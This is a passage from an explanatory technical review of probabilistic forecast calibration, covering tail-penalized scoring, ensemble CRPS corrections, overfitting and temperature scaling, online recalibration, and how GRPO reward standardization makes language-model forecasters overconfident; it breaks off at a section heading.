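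### Strong winds in the United Kingdom

Wessel and colleagues then tried these penalties on real wind speed forecasts made three days ahead for 124 British weather stations. They trained the models on data from April 2019 to December 2020 and tested them on the following 15 months. Winds above 12.5 meters per second, about the top 2.5% of the training data, counted as extreme.

They compared three kinds of model:

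- The *linear model* resembles the one from 2005, but uses a normal distribution cut off at zero, since wind speed cannot be negative.
- The *distributional network* has the same shape, but a neural network chooses its center and width.
- The *generative network* has no fixed shape. It turns random numbers into possible wind speeds, and 250 of these make up a forecast.

After training on the CRPS alone, all three models were fairly well calibrated overall but not for strong winds. The linear model's upper tail was too light. The distributional network, trained 100 times from different random starting points, had similar CRPS values and good overall calibration every time, but its tail calibration ranged from reasonable to very poor. The generative network, also trained 100 times from different starting points, was miscalibrated for strong winds every time.

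The next table shows the effect of adding each of three terms separately to the CRPS, with γ set to 5. The third term, the *weighted CRPS*, counts only thresholds above 12.5 meters per second. Adding it to the ordinary CRPS puts more emphasis on strong winds and keeps the total a proper score. The figures are changes relative to the same kind of model trained on the CRPS alone, and positive numbers are improvements. Figures for the networks are averages over the 100 runs.

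| Model | Added term | CRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Overall miscalibration | −0.3% | +17% | −10% |
| Linear | Tail miscalibration | −4.8% | −187% | +65% |
| Linear | Weighted CRPS | −0.1% | −14% | +45% |
| Distributional network | Overall miscalibration | −0.1% | +41% | −59% |
| Distributional network | Tail miscalibration | −0.1% | −16% | +2% |
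| Distributional network | Weighted CRPS | −0.1% | +10% | +49% |
| Generative network | Overall miscalibration | −0.02% | +15% | +33% |
| Generative network | Tail miscalibration | −1.0% | −42% | +57% |
| Generative network | Weighted CRPS | −0.2% | +1% | +49% |

The linear model shows the clearest conflict between overall calibration and calibration in the tail. The shape of its forecast distribution cannot fit both ordinary and strong winds, so the tail penalty makes forecasts for ordinary winds too wide. Overall miscalibration nearly triples, but it was small to begin with, and the improvement in the tail is larger in absolute terms.

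By contrast, some of the 100 distributional networks had much better tails than others at almost the same CRPS, so calibration for strong winds could be improved with almost no loss in CRPS. Training often missed this improvement because strong winds are rare and tail errors hardly affect the average CRPS. The weighted CRPS gave those errors more weight, and calibration improved both overall and in the tail. The tail penalty was less successful. It made the 100 networks more alike, improving those with the worst tails and slightly harming some that were already good.

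The generative networks also have poor tails, even though their forecast distributions have no fixed shape, so a wrong shape is not the only cause. Rare events provide little training data, and the CRPS gives them little weight. This problem is closer to a failure of the second assumption, that the training score approximates the expected score, than of the first.

Tail penalties also need careful design. When Wessel and colleagues penalized only errors in how far winds exceeded the threshold, the histogram for the strongest winds became flatter, but the networks greatly overpredicted how often winds would exceed the threshold. Both the CRPS and overall calibration became much worse.

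### Letting the user set the balance

Wilks adds a penalty to the proper score, whereas Chung, Char and colleagues (2020) replace the score in *Beyond Pinball Loss*. They object that pinball loss, the usual proper score for quantiles, strikes an arbitrary balance between calibration and sharpness, which can heavily favor sharpness in very flexible models.

They support this with a theorem that, for any finite data set and any model whose quantiles are calibrated on it, another model exists with a lower pinball loss on the same data but worse calibration. For example, a model that has memorized every outcome can give that outcome as every quantile from 10% to 90%. Its pinball loss on those data is zero, but every outcome is at or below its 10% quantile, rather than about 10% of them. This result depends on memorizing a finite data set, so it does not show that pinball loss favors miscalibration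 on new cases.

Their experiment on artificial data is better evidence. As training continued, the pinball loss on test data kept falling while calibration on the same data got worse. At the stopping point indicated by the validation data, the forecasts were narrower than the true noise. Since the total loss was still falling, the rest of the score was improving by more than calibration was worsening.

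Chung and colleagues' alternative has one term for calibration and another for sharpness, and the user chooses their weights. The calibration term pushes a predicted 90% quantile, for example, up toward the outcomes above it if fewer than 90% of outcomes fall below it, and down if more than 90% do.

A user can state a priority for calibration directly this way, but the new loss can give a wrong forecast a better value than the true distribution. In the earlier example of settled and unsettled days, the ideal forecaster and the faulty one, whose variances were wrong on both kinds of day, would both get a perfect mark for average calibration. The faulty one would get a better mark for sharpness because its intervals are narrower on average. Chung and colleagues partly address this problem by also training on groups of similar cases. If one group contained only unsettled days, the faulty forecaster's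 errors there could no longer cancel against those on settled days. Adding a miscalibration penalty to a strictly proper score avoids the problem because the true distribution remains the best forecast.

### Penalizing wide intervals

Baran and Mihalina (2026), in *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts*, push in the opposite direction. They were concerned that statistical correction widens ensemble forecasts too much, so they trained networks to minimize

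CRPS + 0.006 × width of the 96% interval.

They hoped that a penalty on width would force the networks to place the center of each distribution more accurately. They tested five networks on temperature forecasts for 122 European stations, using 2017 data for training and 2018 data for testing. The penalty made the intervals 8.2% to 12.5% narrower. Coverage fell by about 2%, and the CRPS improved slightly for every network.

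Most of this would happen even if the networks learned nothing new about the weather. With this penalty, a forecaster who already knows the true normal distribution does best by reporting a standard deviation that is 8.3% too small. Coverage of the 96% intervals then falls to 94%, a relative drop of 2%, while the CRPS gets worse by less than 0.2%. Because the CRPS is so flat near its optimum, a forecaster can become noticeably overconfident with little change in the score, so a stable CRPS is weak evidence that the forecasts are still calibrated.

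Before the penalty, coverage was already too low in four of the five networks, at about 94%, and the penalty lowered it to about 92%. In the fifth, the penalty lowered coverage from 96.2%, which was almost exactly right, to 94.5%.

The small improvements in CRPS may have come from the penalty helping the training algorithm get past a poor solution, as Baran and Mihalina intended. Four of the penalized networks also had a better CRPS on the *training* data than the networks trained on the CRPS alone, so training on the CRPS alone had not found the lowest CRPS available. The improvements therefore don't show that the best forecasts in the family were too wide.

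### Small ensembles and the fair CRPS

Some models, like the generative network, produce a set of possible outcomes instead of a formula for the distribution. One can compute the CRPS of an ensemble with members x₁ to x_N as

CRPS = average distance from the members to the observation − ½ × average distance between members.

The first term penalizes members far from the observation, and the second rewards spread. In the ordinary version, the second average covers all N² pairs, including each member paired with itself. Those N distances are zero, so they lower the average and the score rewards spread too little.

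The effect is large in small ensembles. Suppose the outcome follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a model draws its members independently from a normal distribution with the same center. The members' standard deviation that gives the best expected score is 0.53 for 3 members, 0.83 for 10 and 0.96 for 50. Training on the ordinary CRPS therefore makes small ensembles overconfident. The CRPS of the full distribution is proper, but estimating it from a few members changes the optimum. The narrower forecasts contain no additional information, so this is not a trade-off between calibration and informativeness.

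The *fair CRPS* leaves out the zero distances and averages over the N(N − 1) pairs of different members. For any number of members, its expected value equals the CRPS of the distribution they were drawn from, so in this example the best standard deviation is always 1. Wessel and colleagues used it when adding the penalties to their generative networks because it let them work with 50 members at a time instead of 250.

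The correction requires the members to be independent draws. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, shows what happens when they are not. He starts with a simple correction that rescales the ensemble's average and then stretches or shrinks the members around it:

new member = b × average + c × (old member − average).

Every new member now depends on all the old ones through their average. Members' deviations from their own average always add up to zero, so stretching these deviations increases the distances between members more than it increases their distances from the observation. The fair CRPS then rewards spread too much.

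Roberts works out the best values of b and c for simulated ensembles that need no correction. With 10 members, minimizing the fair CRPS makes the spread 24% too large compared with the typical error of the ensemble's average. With 3 members, the spread is almost two and a half times too large, yet the fair CRPS appears to improve from 0.564 to 0.446. Minimizing the ordinary CRPS keeps the spread in line with the error here, but makes the members vary too little from one occasion to the next. Both problems shrink as the ensemble grows.

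The same failure occurs in neural networks. Roberts trained a *transformer*, a network that lets different parts of its input influence one another, to correct ECMWF forecasts of weekly temperatures up to six weeks ahead. In one existing design, the ensemble members influence one another. When trained on the fair CRPS with 9 members, this network produced a spread about 20% too large. With 3 members, the spread was 2.8 times the error, and the errors were about ten times those of the uncorrected forecasts.

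Roberts then changed the network to process each member separately and combine information across forecast weeks instead. Spread and error now matched closely, whether training used 3 or 9 members. The new network did little beyond removing average biases, so he presents it as a demonstration rather than a system ready for use.

Testing the first network on new data did not reveal its fault as long as the test also used the fair CRPS and 9-member ensembles. In that test, with average biases removed, the network appeared to improve the forecasts for weeks two to six. When Roberts applied the same network to 100-member ensembles, the resulting forecasts appeared to be worse than the uncorrected ones.

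## Limited training data and recalibration afterwards

Training lowers the average score on past cases, while users care about the score on new ones. The two averages are nearly equal when data are plentiful, but they diverge when a flexible model is trained many times on the same limited set of cases. The model then usually becomes overconfident, even if its model family includes calibrated forecasters.

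### How a good fit produces overconfidence

Suppose a neural network has learned to give 88% to the actual outcome on every training day. Doubling the weights in its last layer doubles the log odds of its forecasts, which raises 88% to 98%. Doubling them again raises it to 99.97%. Suppose also that the network is as confident on new days as on training days but favors the actual outcome only 90% of the time.

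| Stated confidence | Log score, training days | Log score, new days | Calibration error, new days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.127 | 0.327 | 0.002 |
| 98% | 0.018 | 0.418 | 0.093 |
| 99.97% | 0.0003 | 0.800 | 0.475 |

The training score never reaches zero, so more confidence always improves it. The network is right on every training day, so the calibrated forecast for those days is 100%, and more confidence moves the forecasts closer to it. On new days, more confidence only makes the score worse. The network still separates those days as well as before, with a constant refinement error of 0.325, so all of the deterioration is calibration error.

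In a real network the other weights change at the same time, and those changes may still help it tell new cases apart. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports this pattern in a 110-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures of 100 kinds of object. Late in training, the classifier's log score on test pictures got worse while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. A network of the same kind had an ECE of 16.5% after training, compared with 4.9% for a much older five-layer design. Calibration was also worse in networks that were deeper, wider or trained with a weaker penalty on large weights, though the researchers did not claim to have shown that these differences caused it.

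"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" concluded that the network learns to classify better at the expense of its probabilities. However, *temperature scaling* could restore calibration after training by adjusting a single number. It divides the log odds by a constant T, chosen to give the best log score on held-out cases. With many classes, it instead divides the raw scores from which the network computes its probabilities. This reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5% to 1.3% without changing any of the network's top choices, so the better classification did not depend on the overconfidence.

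More recent work shows how far calibration on training cases and on new ones can diverge. Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, followed small image classifiers through training with several optimizers, the algorithms that adjust the weights. With an optimizer called Muon, the ECE on training pictures fell almost to zero but stayed high on test pictures. Their explanation uses the *margin*, the amount by which the raw score of the correct class exceeds that of its closest rival. They prove that the ECE is at most

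(K − 1) × average of e^(−m),

where K is the number of classes and m is the smallest margin at or near each input. Training can push every margin on the training set up until this bound is close to zero. On new pictures, each mistake has a negative margin and adds more than 1 to the sum being averaged, so the bound no longer forces the ECE to be small. Muon produced unusually large training margins, which also made the network very confident about the new pictures it got wrong.

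### Large models and fine-tuning

Large models often see each training case only once. Each case is then new to the model when it is scored, so the training score is a fair sample of the model's score on new cases, and the model has little opportunity to become overconfident through memorization. Berta and colleagues give this as a reason why large models trained in a single pass tend to be approximately calibrated. This explanation is consistent with the good calibration of the base language models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested.

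Fine-tuning such a model for a particular task usually means several passes over a much smaller data set, and the problem can return. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned an image network on 5,994 photographs of 200 bird species, its ECE was 9.2%. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports a similar problem in language models that state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100. In one case, standard fine-tuning raised the Brier score of these statements by 14.7 points, and a gentler method raised it by 9.1. Some of this increase may be due to lost informativeness. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared 216 combinations of data set, model and confidence measure, and found that the quality of the confidence scores could change substantially from one pass to the next.

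Overfitting is only one reason assistants are worse calibrated than base models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. More training data of the same kind might not fix this difference.

### Two minima in one training run

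Engineers usually guard against overfitting by *early stopping*. They compute the score on a held-out validation set after every pass through the training data (an *epoch*) and keep the version of the model with the best score. Berta and colleagues argue that this score is the sum of calibration error and refinement error, which reach their minima at different epochs. In a typical image network, calibration error starts to rise while refinement error is still falling, so the version with the best score is already somewhat overconfident and not yet as informative as it could become.

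They propose choosing the epoch by refinement error alone and removing the calibration error afterwards. Refinement error is the score that remains after the best recalibration, so they estimate it by fitting a temperature after each epoch and recording the resulting validation score.

They tested this with two image networks on CIFAR-100 and two easier datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, training each network ten times on each dataset for 300 epochs. The table gives the average log score on test images. They applied temperature scaling to every model at the end, so the columns differ only in how they chose the epoch.

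| Network and pictures | Chosen by log score | Chosen by estimated refinement error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.119 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.120 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.771 |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.109 |

The gain is about 3% on CIFAR-100, well outside the uncertainty of the averages, and close to zero on SVHN. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 hardly changed, so the better score came from better probabilities. On CIFAR-10, choosing the epoch by the Brier score, which is less sensitive to overconfidence than the log score, worked about as well as the new method.

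The second test used 196 tabular data sets, with 1,000 to 100,000 cases each, and three kinds of model, one based on decision trees and two on neural networks. For each data set, the researchers tried 30 random settings per model on five random splits, and used the validation set to choose the settings, the epoch and the temperature. On the 65 data sets with at least 10,000 cases, the new method improved the log score in most comparisons. On smaller ones, the results were too noisy to show which method was better. A data set of 10,000 cases leaves 1,600 for validation, and with fewer than that, chance has more influence on which epoch looks best.

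Both errors can therefore be lower than at the epoch with the best score. Recalibrating the final model largely removes the apparent trade-off seen during training.

### Direction and length

Berta and colleagues explain the two minima with a model simple enough to solve. Suppose two instruments in the town give readings x₁ and x₂, which average 0.8 and 0.6 on rainy days and −0.8 and −0.6 on dry days. The readings vary independently around these averages, with normal distributions of standard deviation 1. Half of all days are rainy. The true log odds of rain are then 1.6x₁ + 1.2x₂. A logistic regression forecasts log odds of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with the weights learned in training.

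We can think of the weights as an arrow. Its length is the model's *confidence*, because longer arrows produce more extreme forecasts. Its direction determines how the model combines the instruments, and so how well it separates rainy from dry days. Berta and colleagues measure this by the model's *expertise*:

expertise = (w · w*) / |w|,

where w* = (1.6, 1.2) holds the true weights, w · w* = 1.6w₁ + 1.2w₂, and |w| is the length of w. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number leaves the expertise unchanged. The refinement error depends only on the expertise, and the calibration error is zero exactly when confidence equals expertise.

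Suppose that the model uses only the first instrument early in training, and that later its weights point in the right direction but have grown too large.

| Weights | Confidence | Expertise | Wrong side of 50% | Calibration error | Refinement error | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early: (1.6, 0) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 21% | 0 | 0.449 | 0.449 |
| Late: (4, 3) | 5 | 2 | 16% | 0.140 | 0.356 | 0.496 |
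| Late, rescaled: (1.6, 1.2) | 2 | 2 | 16% | 0 | 0.356 | 0.356 |

Early stopping on the log score would keep the early model, because its score of 0.449 is better than the late model's 0.496. But multiplying the late model's weights by 0.4, which is temperature scaling with T = 2.5, removes all of its calibration error and leaves its refinement error unchanged. The late model is then as well calibrated as the early one without becoming less informative.

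The result holds for any number of inputs, including correlated ones, but it depends on the distributions being normal. If rainy and dry days were not equally common, the correction would also need to add a constant to the log odds. Temperature scaling would not help in the earlier example where the true probabilities form a staircase.

Berta and colleagues also worked out the theoretical results of training in this setting with many inputs, using logistic regression with a penalty on the squared length of the weights. Weakening the penalty lets the weights grow, much as longer training does. In one example with half as many inputs as cases, calibration error and refinement error reached their minima at different penalties, and choosing the penalty by refinement error improved the final log score by 2%. Simulations with 2,000 cases closely matched the theory.

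As the penalty weakens, the order in which calibration error and refinement error reach their minima depends on how the useful information is spread over the inputs. When most inputs are about equally informative, calibration error nearly always reaches its minimum first, as in the image networks. When a few good inputs are mixed with many poor ones, refinement error tends to reach its minimum first, and choosing by total score means fitting for too long. Berta and colleagues suggest that genomics may be like this. When the inputs range widely in quality, either order can occur, depending on how hard the problem is and how many cases there are per input. Choosing by refinement error improved the score in all three situations, by up to 25% where the minima were far apart.

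### Which corrections keep the information

Strictly increasing corrections, such as temperature scaling for a yes/no event, preserve informativeness because they never give two different forecasts the same value. *Isotonic regression*, the other common method, finds the non-decreasing function that scores best on held-out data. It can correct more complicated errors, but it may merge different forecasts. Suppose it rained on 70 of 100 held-out days with a forecast of 60%, and on 66 of 100 with a forecast of 65%. Isotonic regression would replace both forecasts with 68%, which loses information if the 65% days really are rainier.

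With more than two classes, temperature scaling still keeps different forecasts different, but it can change how cases rank for a single class. Suppose one forecast gives three classes 50%, 50% and 0%, and another gives them 48%, 26% and 26%. Scaling with T = 0.5 leaves the first forecast unchanged but raises the second forecast's probability for the first class to 63%. The second case now ranks above the first for that class, so AUC can change even though no information has been lost.

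Flexible corrections also need more held-out data. Guo and colleagues compared several methods by their ECE on test data. *Matrix scaling*, the most flexible method in the next table, recomputes each class's raw score from the raw scores of all classes.

| Network and data | Before | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 16.5% | 1.3% | 5.0% | 25.5% |
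| ResNet-50, bird species | 9.2% | 1.9% | 5.2% | 21.1% |
| DAN, Reuters news | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.6% |

With 100 classes, matrix scaling fits about 10,000 parameters to 5,000 held-out pictures. It overfits them and makes calibration worse, repeating the original problem on a smaller scale. Temperature scaling fits one parameter and works well on the two image networks, which suggests that most of their miscalibration is general overconfidence. The Reuters network was already well calibrated, and no method in the table improved it.

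### Why an improper score can help

Some engineers avoid overconfidence by training on a score that is not proper. The *focal loss* multiplies the log score by a factor that shrinks as the forecast for the correct class improves:

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ log p,

where p is the probability that the model gave to what happened and γ is a positive number, often 2 or 3. Cases that the model already gets right with confidence then count for very little.

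Under the focal loss with γ = 2, a forecaster who knows that the chance of rain is 80% minimizes the expected loss by reporting about 62%. Yet networks trained on the focal loss are often better calibrated on new cases than those trained on the log score. Komisarenko and Kull (2024) explain why in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*. They prove that the focal loss is equivalent to a proper score applied after a fixed function that raises confidence. For γ = 2, this function turns the 62% back into 80%. Training therefore fits the raised forecasts to the training data, but the network in use reports the lower forecasts from before the increase.

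For yes/no events, the fixed function is almost the same as multiplying the log odds by 0.95γ + 0.85. When γ = 2, the network's reported log odds are about 2.75 times smaller than those that fit the training data. Komisarenko and Kull note that networks trained on the log score often need a temperature between 1.5 and 3, while those trained on the focal loss often need one close to 1. The underconfidence from the focal loss roughly cancels the overconfidence from overfitting.

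The focal loss thus works much like a temperature chosen before training. How well it works depends on whether γ matches the amount of overfitting, and the best value varies greatly between data sets. With unlimited data there would be no overfitting to offset, and the focal loss would make the forecasts underconfident. Temperature scaling instead lets engineers measure the overconfidence before correcting it.

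### When conditions change

Guo and colleagues assume that the training, held-out and test cases all come from the same distribution. A correction fitted under one set of conditions can fail under another. Suppose the second instrument breaks and its readings become noise. The rescaled model with weights (1.6, 1.2), which was perfectly calibrated before, still has a confidence of 2, but its expertise is now only 1.28. It is therefore overconfident, and its weights need to shrink by another 36%.

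Not every change has this effect. If cloudy days increase to three quarters of all days, but it still rains on 80% of cloudy days and 20% of clear days, forecaster C's forecasts remain calibrated. Forecaster A's 50% was right only for the old mix of days and is now too low, because it rains on 65% of all days. A more informative forecaster can therefore be more robust to this kind of change, because its forecasts already take the sky into account.

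The ECE can change even when the right correction stays the same. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025), in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*, give an example with two kinds of case, both with a true chance of 50%. A model forecasts 30% for the first kind and 60% for the second. Its ECE, the average gap between forecast and frequency, is 20 percentage points if all cases are of the first kind and 10 if all are of the second, but in both situations the right correction replaces each forecast with 50%. A higher ECE after conditions change is therefore not enough to show that an existing correction is out of date.

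Pretraining on broad data seems to improve calibration. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that image classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models were better calibrated under changed conditions than those trained from scratch, and attributed this to the pretraining rather than the models' size. Recalibration methods designed for such changes still improved the fine-tuned models' calibration considerably.

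### Recalibrating as outcomes arrive

A forecaster who learns each outcome soon afterwards can keep updating the correction. When B says 95%, the method that Foster and Hart call *calibeating* replaces that forecast with the frequency of rain on all earlier days when B said 95%. If it rained on 41 of 50 such days, the corrected forecast is 82%.

Using only earlier days costs surprisingly little. Take n days with the same original forecast, let yᵢ be the outcome on the i-th of them, and let ȳᵢ be the average of the first i outcomes. Foster and Hart use the identity

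Σ (yᵢ − ȳₙ)² = Σ (1 − 1/i)(yᵢ − ȳᵢ₋₁)².

The left side is the total Brier score of someone who knew the final frequency from the start, which is these days' contribution to refinement error. The total score of the corrected forecasts is the right side without the factor (1 − 1/i). The difference is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which grows only like the logarithm of n. If the original forecaster uses N different probabilities over t days, the average Brier score of the corrected forecasts exceeds the original refinement error by at most

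(N/t)(ln(t/N) + 1),

whatever the weather does. For B, with N = 2, this is 0.014 after 1,000 days, less than B's calibration error of 0.0225. In the ordinary weather of the town the method works faster than the bound guarantees. If it starts from 50% for each label, its average score overtakes B's after about two months, and after a year it is about 0.166, compared with 0.1825 for B and 0.16 for C.

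The bound is useful only if the same forecasts recur often. A neural network may never output the same probability twice, so its forecasts would need rounding first, which discards some information. Even with forecasts rounded to whole percentages, the bound is 0.057 after 10,000 days. The corrected forecasts are also not guaranteed to be calibrated themselves, though Foster and Hart give a randomized method that achieves both goals. They later show that the simple method also works for other proper scores if their penalties change smoothly enough with the forecast, but not for every bounded proper score.

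The guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, but it is less useful when conditions change. Suppose that halfway through the record, the frequency of rain falls from 80% to 20% on B's "95%" days and rises from 20% to 80% on B's "5%" days. Over the whole record it rains on half the days with each forecast, so B's refinement error is 0.25, no better than A's. The corrected forecasts can then be as uninformative as A's and still satisfy the guarantee. Averaging over only recent days, such as the latest 40 used by the 2005 weather model, would adapt faster. But B forecasts 95% on only about 20 of every 40 days, and a frequency estimated from 20 days is typically off by about nine percentage points.

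## Reinforcement learning that distorts the scoring rule

Limited data can make a model overconfident because the training score is a poor guide to the score on new cases. A model can also become overconfident with plenty of data and a proper score if the training algorithm rescales the score before using it. This has happened with language models that write out their reasoning before stating a probability. In their survey of forecasters built on language models, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) adopt the aim of maximizing sharpness subject to calibration, but note that existing systems often have calibration problems.

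### Turning a score into a reward

An image classifier outputs its probabilities directly, so a computer can calculate how each parameter affects the score and adjust it. This is much harder when the probability comes after several paragraphs of text, because the score depends on randomly sampled words. Engineers therefore use reinforcement learning, with questions about events that have already happened but that the model does not know about. For each question, the model writes several answers, each with reasoning and a final probability. A program scores each probability against the outcome and uses the score as a *reward*, reversing the sign if necessary so that higher is better. A *policy gradient* method then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Nobody grades the reasoning, which changes only because some lines of reasoning lead to better probabilities.

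This indirect method can have the same aim as direct training. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, consider a classifier that samples an option from its own probabilities. Its reward is 1 minus the option's probability if the option is right, and minus that probability if it is wrong. The average policy-gradient step is then exactly half the step of direct training on the Brier score. They prefer direct training where possible, because it reaches the same optimum without the noise from sampling.

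A popular algorithm for models that reason in text is GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization. It samples a group of answers to the same question and computes an *advantage* for each:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The subtraction does no harm to a forecaster's incentives. The division, called *group standardization*, can make overconfidence pay.

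### Subtracting the average

All the answers in a group are scored against the same outcome. Subtracting the group's average reward changes each reward by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same.

The only side effect is a smaller expected advantage, because each answer's own reward is part of the average. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) show in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that with G answers in a group, the expected advantage is (G − 1)/G times its true value. With four answers, it is a quarter smaller. This makes the steps smaller but does not change which probability they favor.

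### Dividing by the spread

Suppose the true chance of rain on cloudy days in the town is 80%. Half of a model's answers for those days are 80% and half are 90%.

| Outcome | Share of cloudy days | Brier score for 80% | Brier score for 90% | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 80% | 0.04 | 0.01 | 90%, by 0.03 |
| Dry | 20% | 0.64 | 0.81 | 80%, by 0.17 |

A forecast of 90% scores better than the honest 80% in 80% of cases, but only by 0.03, and it scores worse by 0.17 in the rest. Its average gain is 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.024 and its average loss is 0.2 × 0.17 = 0.034, so the Brier score favors 80%, as a proper score should.

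The next step is to divide by the standard deviation, which is half the gap between the two rewards in a group with equal numbers of each answer. The better answer therefore gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, whether the gap was 0.03 or 0.17. Training then depends only on how often each answer gets the higher reward, and 90% does so on four cloudy days out of five. Once the model has learned to say 90%, the same process favors 95% over 90%, and then 99% over 95%.

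The division causes less trouble in mathematics, where GRPO first became popular. A mathematical question has one correct answer, so the division can change the question's weight without favoring one possible outcome over another. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) concludes that dividing helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together. Forecasting rewards are noisy because even a perfect forecast can score badly on a particular day.

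### Losing calibration and informativeness together

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 artificial yes/no questions in 20 categories. They drew each category's chance of "yes" uniformly between 0% and 100%. A very simple model was given only the category and predicted a whole percentage from 1% to 99%. The reward was the log score with its sign reversed.

They compared GRPO with three alternatives that don't divide by the standard deviation. The first is GRPO with that division removed. The second, RLOO, subtracts the average reward of the *other* answers in the group. The third, PPO, trains a separate model to predict the reward and subtracts the prediction.

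Their second experiment used real data and Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. Biologists had reduced the activity of about 2,000 genes, one at a time, and measured the effects in individual cells. The model had to estimate the chance that suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in other genes. The researchers tested it on genes left out of training.

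| Training method | ECE, artificial data | AUC, artificial data | ECE, genes | AUC, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

On the artificial data, the model trained with GRPO forecast 99% for every category with a true chance above 50% and 1% for every category below it. Overfitting cannot explain this, because each category had about 500 questions, enough to estimate its frequency well. The top choice was correct 75% of the time under all four methods, so that figure alone would not have revealed the problem.

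The standardized GRPO model became less informative as well as less calibrated, so it did not trade one for the other. Recalibration can repair forecaster B's exaggeration, but this model gave the same 99% to categories with chances of 55% and 95%, and no recalibration can separate them. If chances are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the best recalibration replaces 99% with 75% and 1% with 25%, which leaves resolution at 0.0625 instead of 0.083, a loss of a quarter.

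The gene experiment supports the same conclusion, though the comparison somewhat disadvantages GRPO. Bereket and Leskovec tested all four models at the same point in training, chosen because it was best for the other three. GRPO's reward on validation data had begun to fall much earlier, so early stopping would probably have produced a less overconfident model. They kept the later version to see what continued training with GRPO would lead to.

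### The tilted target

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, work out what standardized training aims for when a question has any number of possible outcomes. Let q be the true probability of an outcome, given the evidence the model has. Let σ be the standard deviation of the rewards that the model's current answers would get if that outcome happened. With large groups, the expected training step pushes the model toward a *tilted target*, in which each outcome's probability is proportional to

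q / (σ + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The target equals the true probabilities only if σ is the same for every outcome.

Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%, and the rewards have a spread of 0.1 if it happens and 0.3 if it does not. Ignoring ε, the weights are 0.7/0.1 = 7 and 0.3/0.3 = 1, so the tilted target is 7/(7 + 1), or 87.5%.

Unequal spreads like these arise naturally because, when a model's answers to a yes/no question cluster closely around some probability, the ratio of the two spreads is approximately the odds of that probability, under both the Brier and the log score. The tilted target's odds are then the true odds multiplied by the model's current odds. On a cloudy day in the town, the true odds of rain are 4 to 1. If the model's answers cluster around the correct 80%, the target's odds are 16 to 1, or 94%, which is almost forecaster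 B's forecast. Once the answers cluster around 94%, the target moves to 98.5%, and it continues toward 100% in the same way.

Bereket and Leskovec found the same feedback loop in simulations where the true chance was 70%. When the model's answers were spread evenly from 1% to 99%, standardization caused almost no bias. The bias appeared as the answers gathered around 70% and grew as they moved past it.

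The tilt can also flatten forecasts. If the true chance is 70% but the model's answers cluster around 30%, the spreads are reversed and the target is 50%. For yes/no questions the flattening is temporary, because the tilt starts to exaggerate the forecast once the answers move above 50%. With more outcomes, the tilt may flatten the distribution or shift probability from one outcome to another. Ye and colleagues prove that the tilt never flattens the forecast if more likely outcomes have smaller spreads.

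The formula describes one moment in training, because the spreads change as the model learns. It also assumes that all the answers in a group rest on the same evidence, which isn't true of a model that runs its own searches.

### Evidence from real forecasting questions

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observed the problem on real questions in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, using the Brier score as the reward. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were at most 10% or at least 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, the share fell to 7.9%. Extreme forecasts can be correct, so these shares alone do not prove overconfidence. But the model trained with standard GRPO sometimes gave a forecast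 of 100% immediately after writing that it might be missing something.

Removing the division sometimes made the model switch between English and Chinese in the middle of an answer, or write gibberish. The researchers added penalties for such text and enlarged the training set to about 110,000 questions. Training a model without the division on the larger set improved its ECE from 0.089 to 0.054 and its Brier score from 0.215 to 0.192.

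*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) reports the opposite symptom. Its models, which were trained on resolved questions and could look up old versions of Wikipedia articles, settled on 50% for every question. Levy blamed the noise in single outcomes, and in a note added in October 2026 regretted keeping the standardization, which Levy believes weakens the results. The tilt alone does not explain this failure, because when a model's answers cluster around 50%, the spreads for the two outcomes are equal and the target is the true probability.

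### AlphaBet and its two gaps

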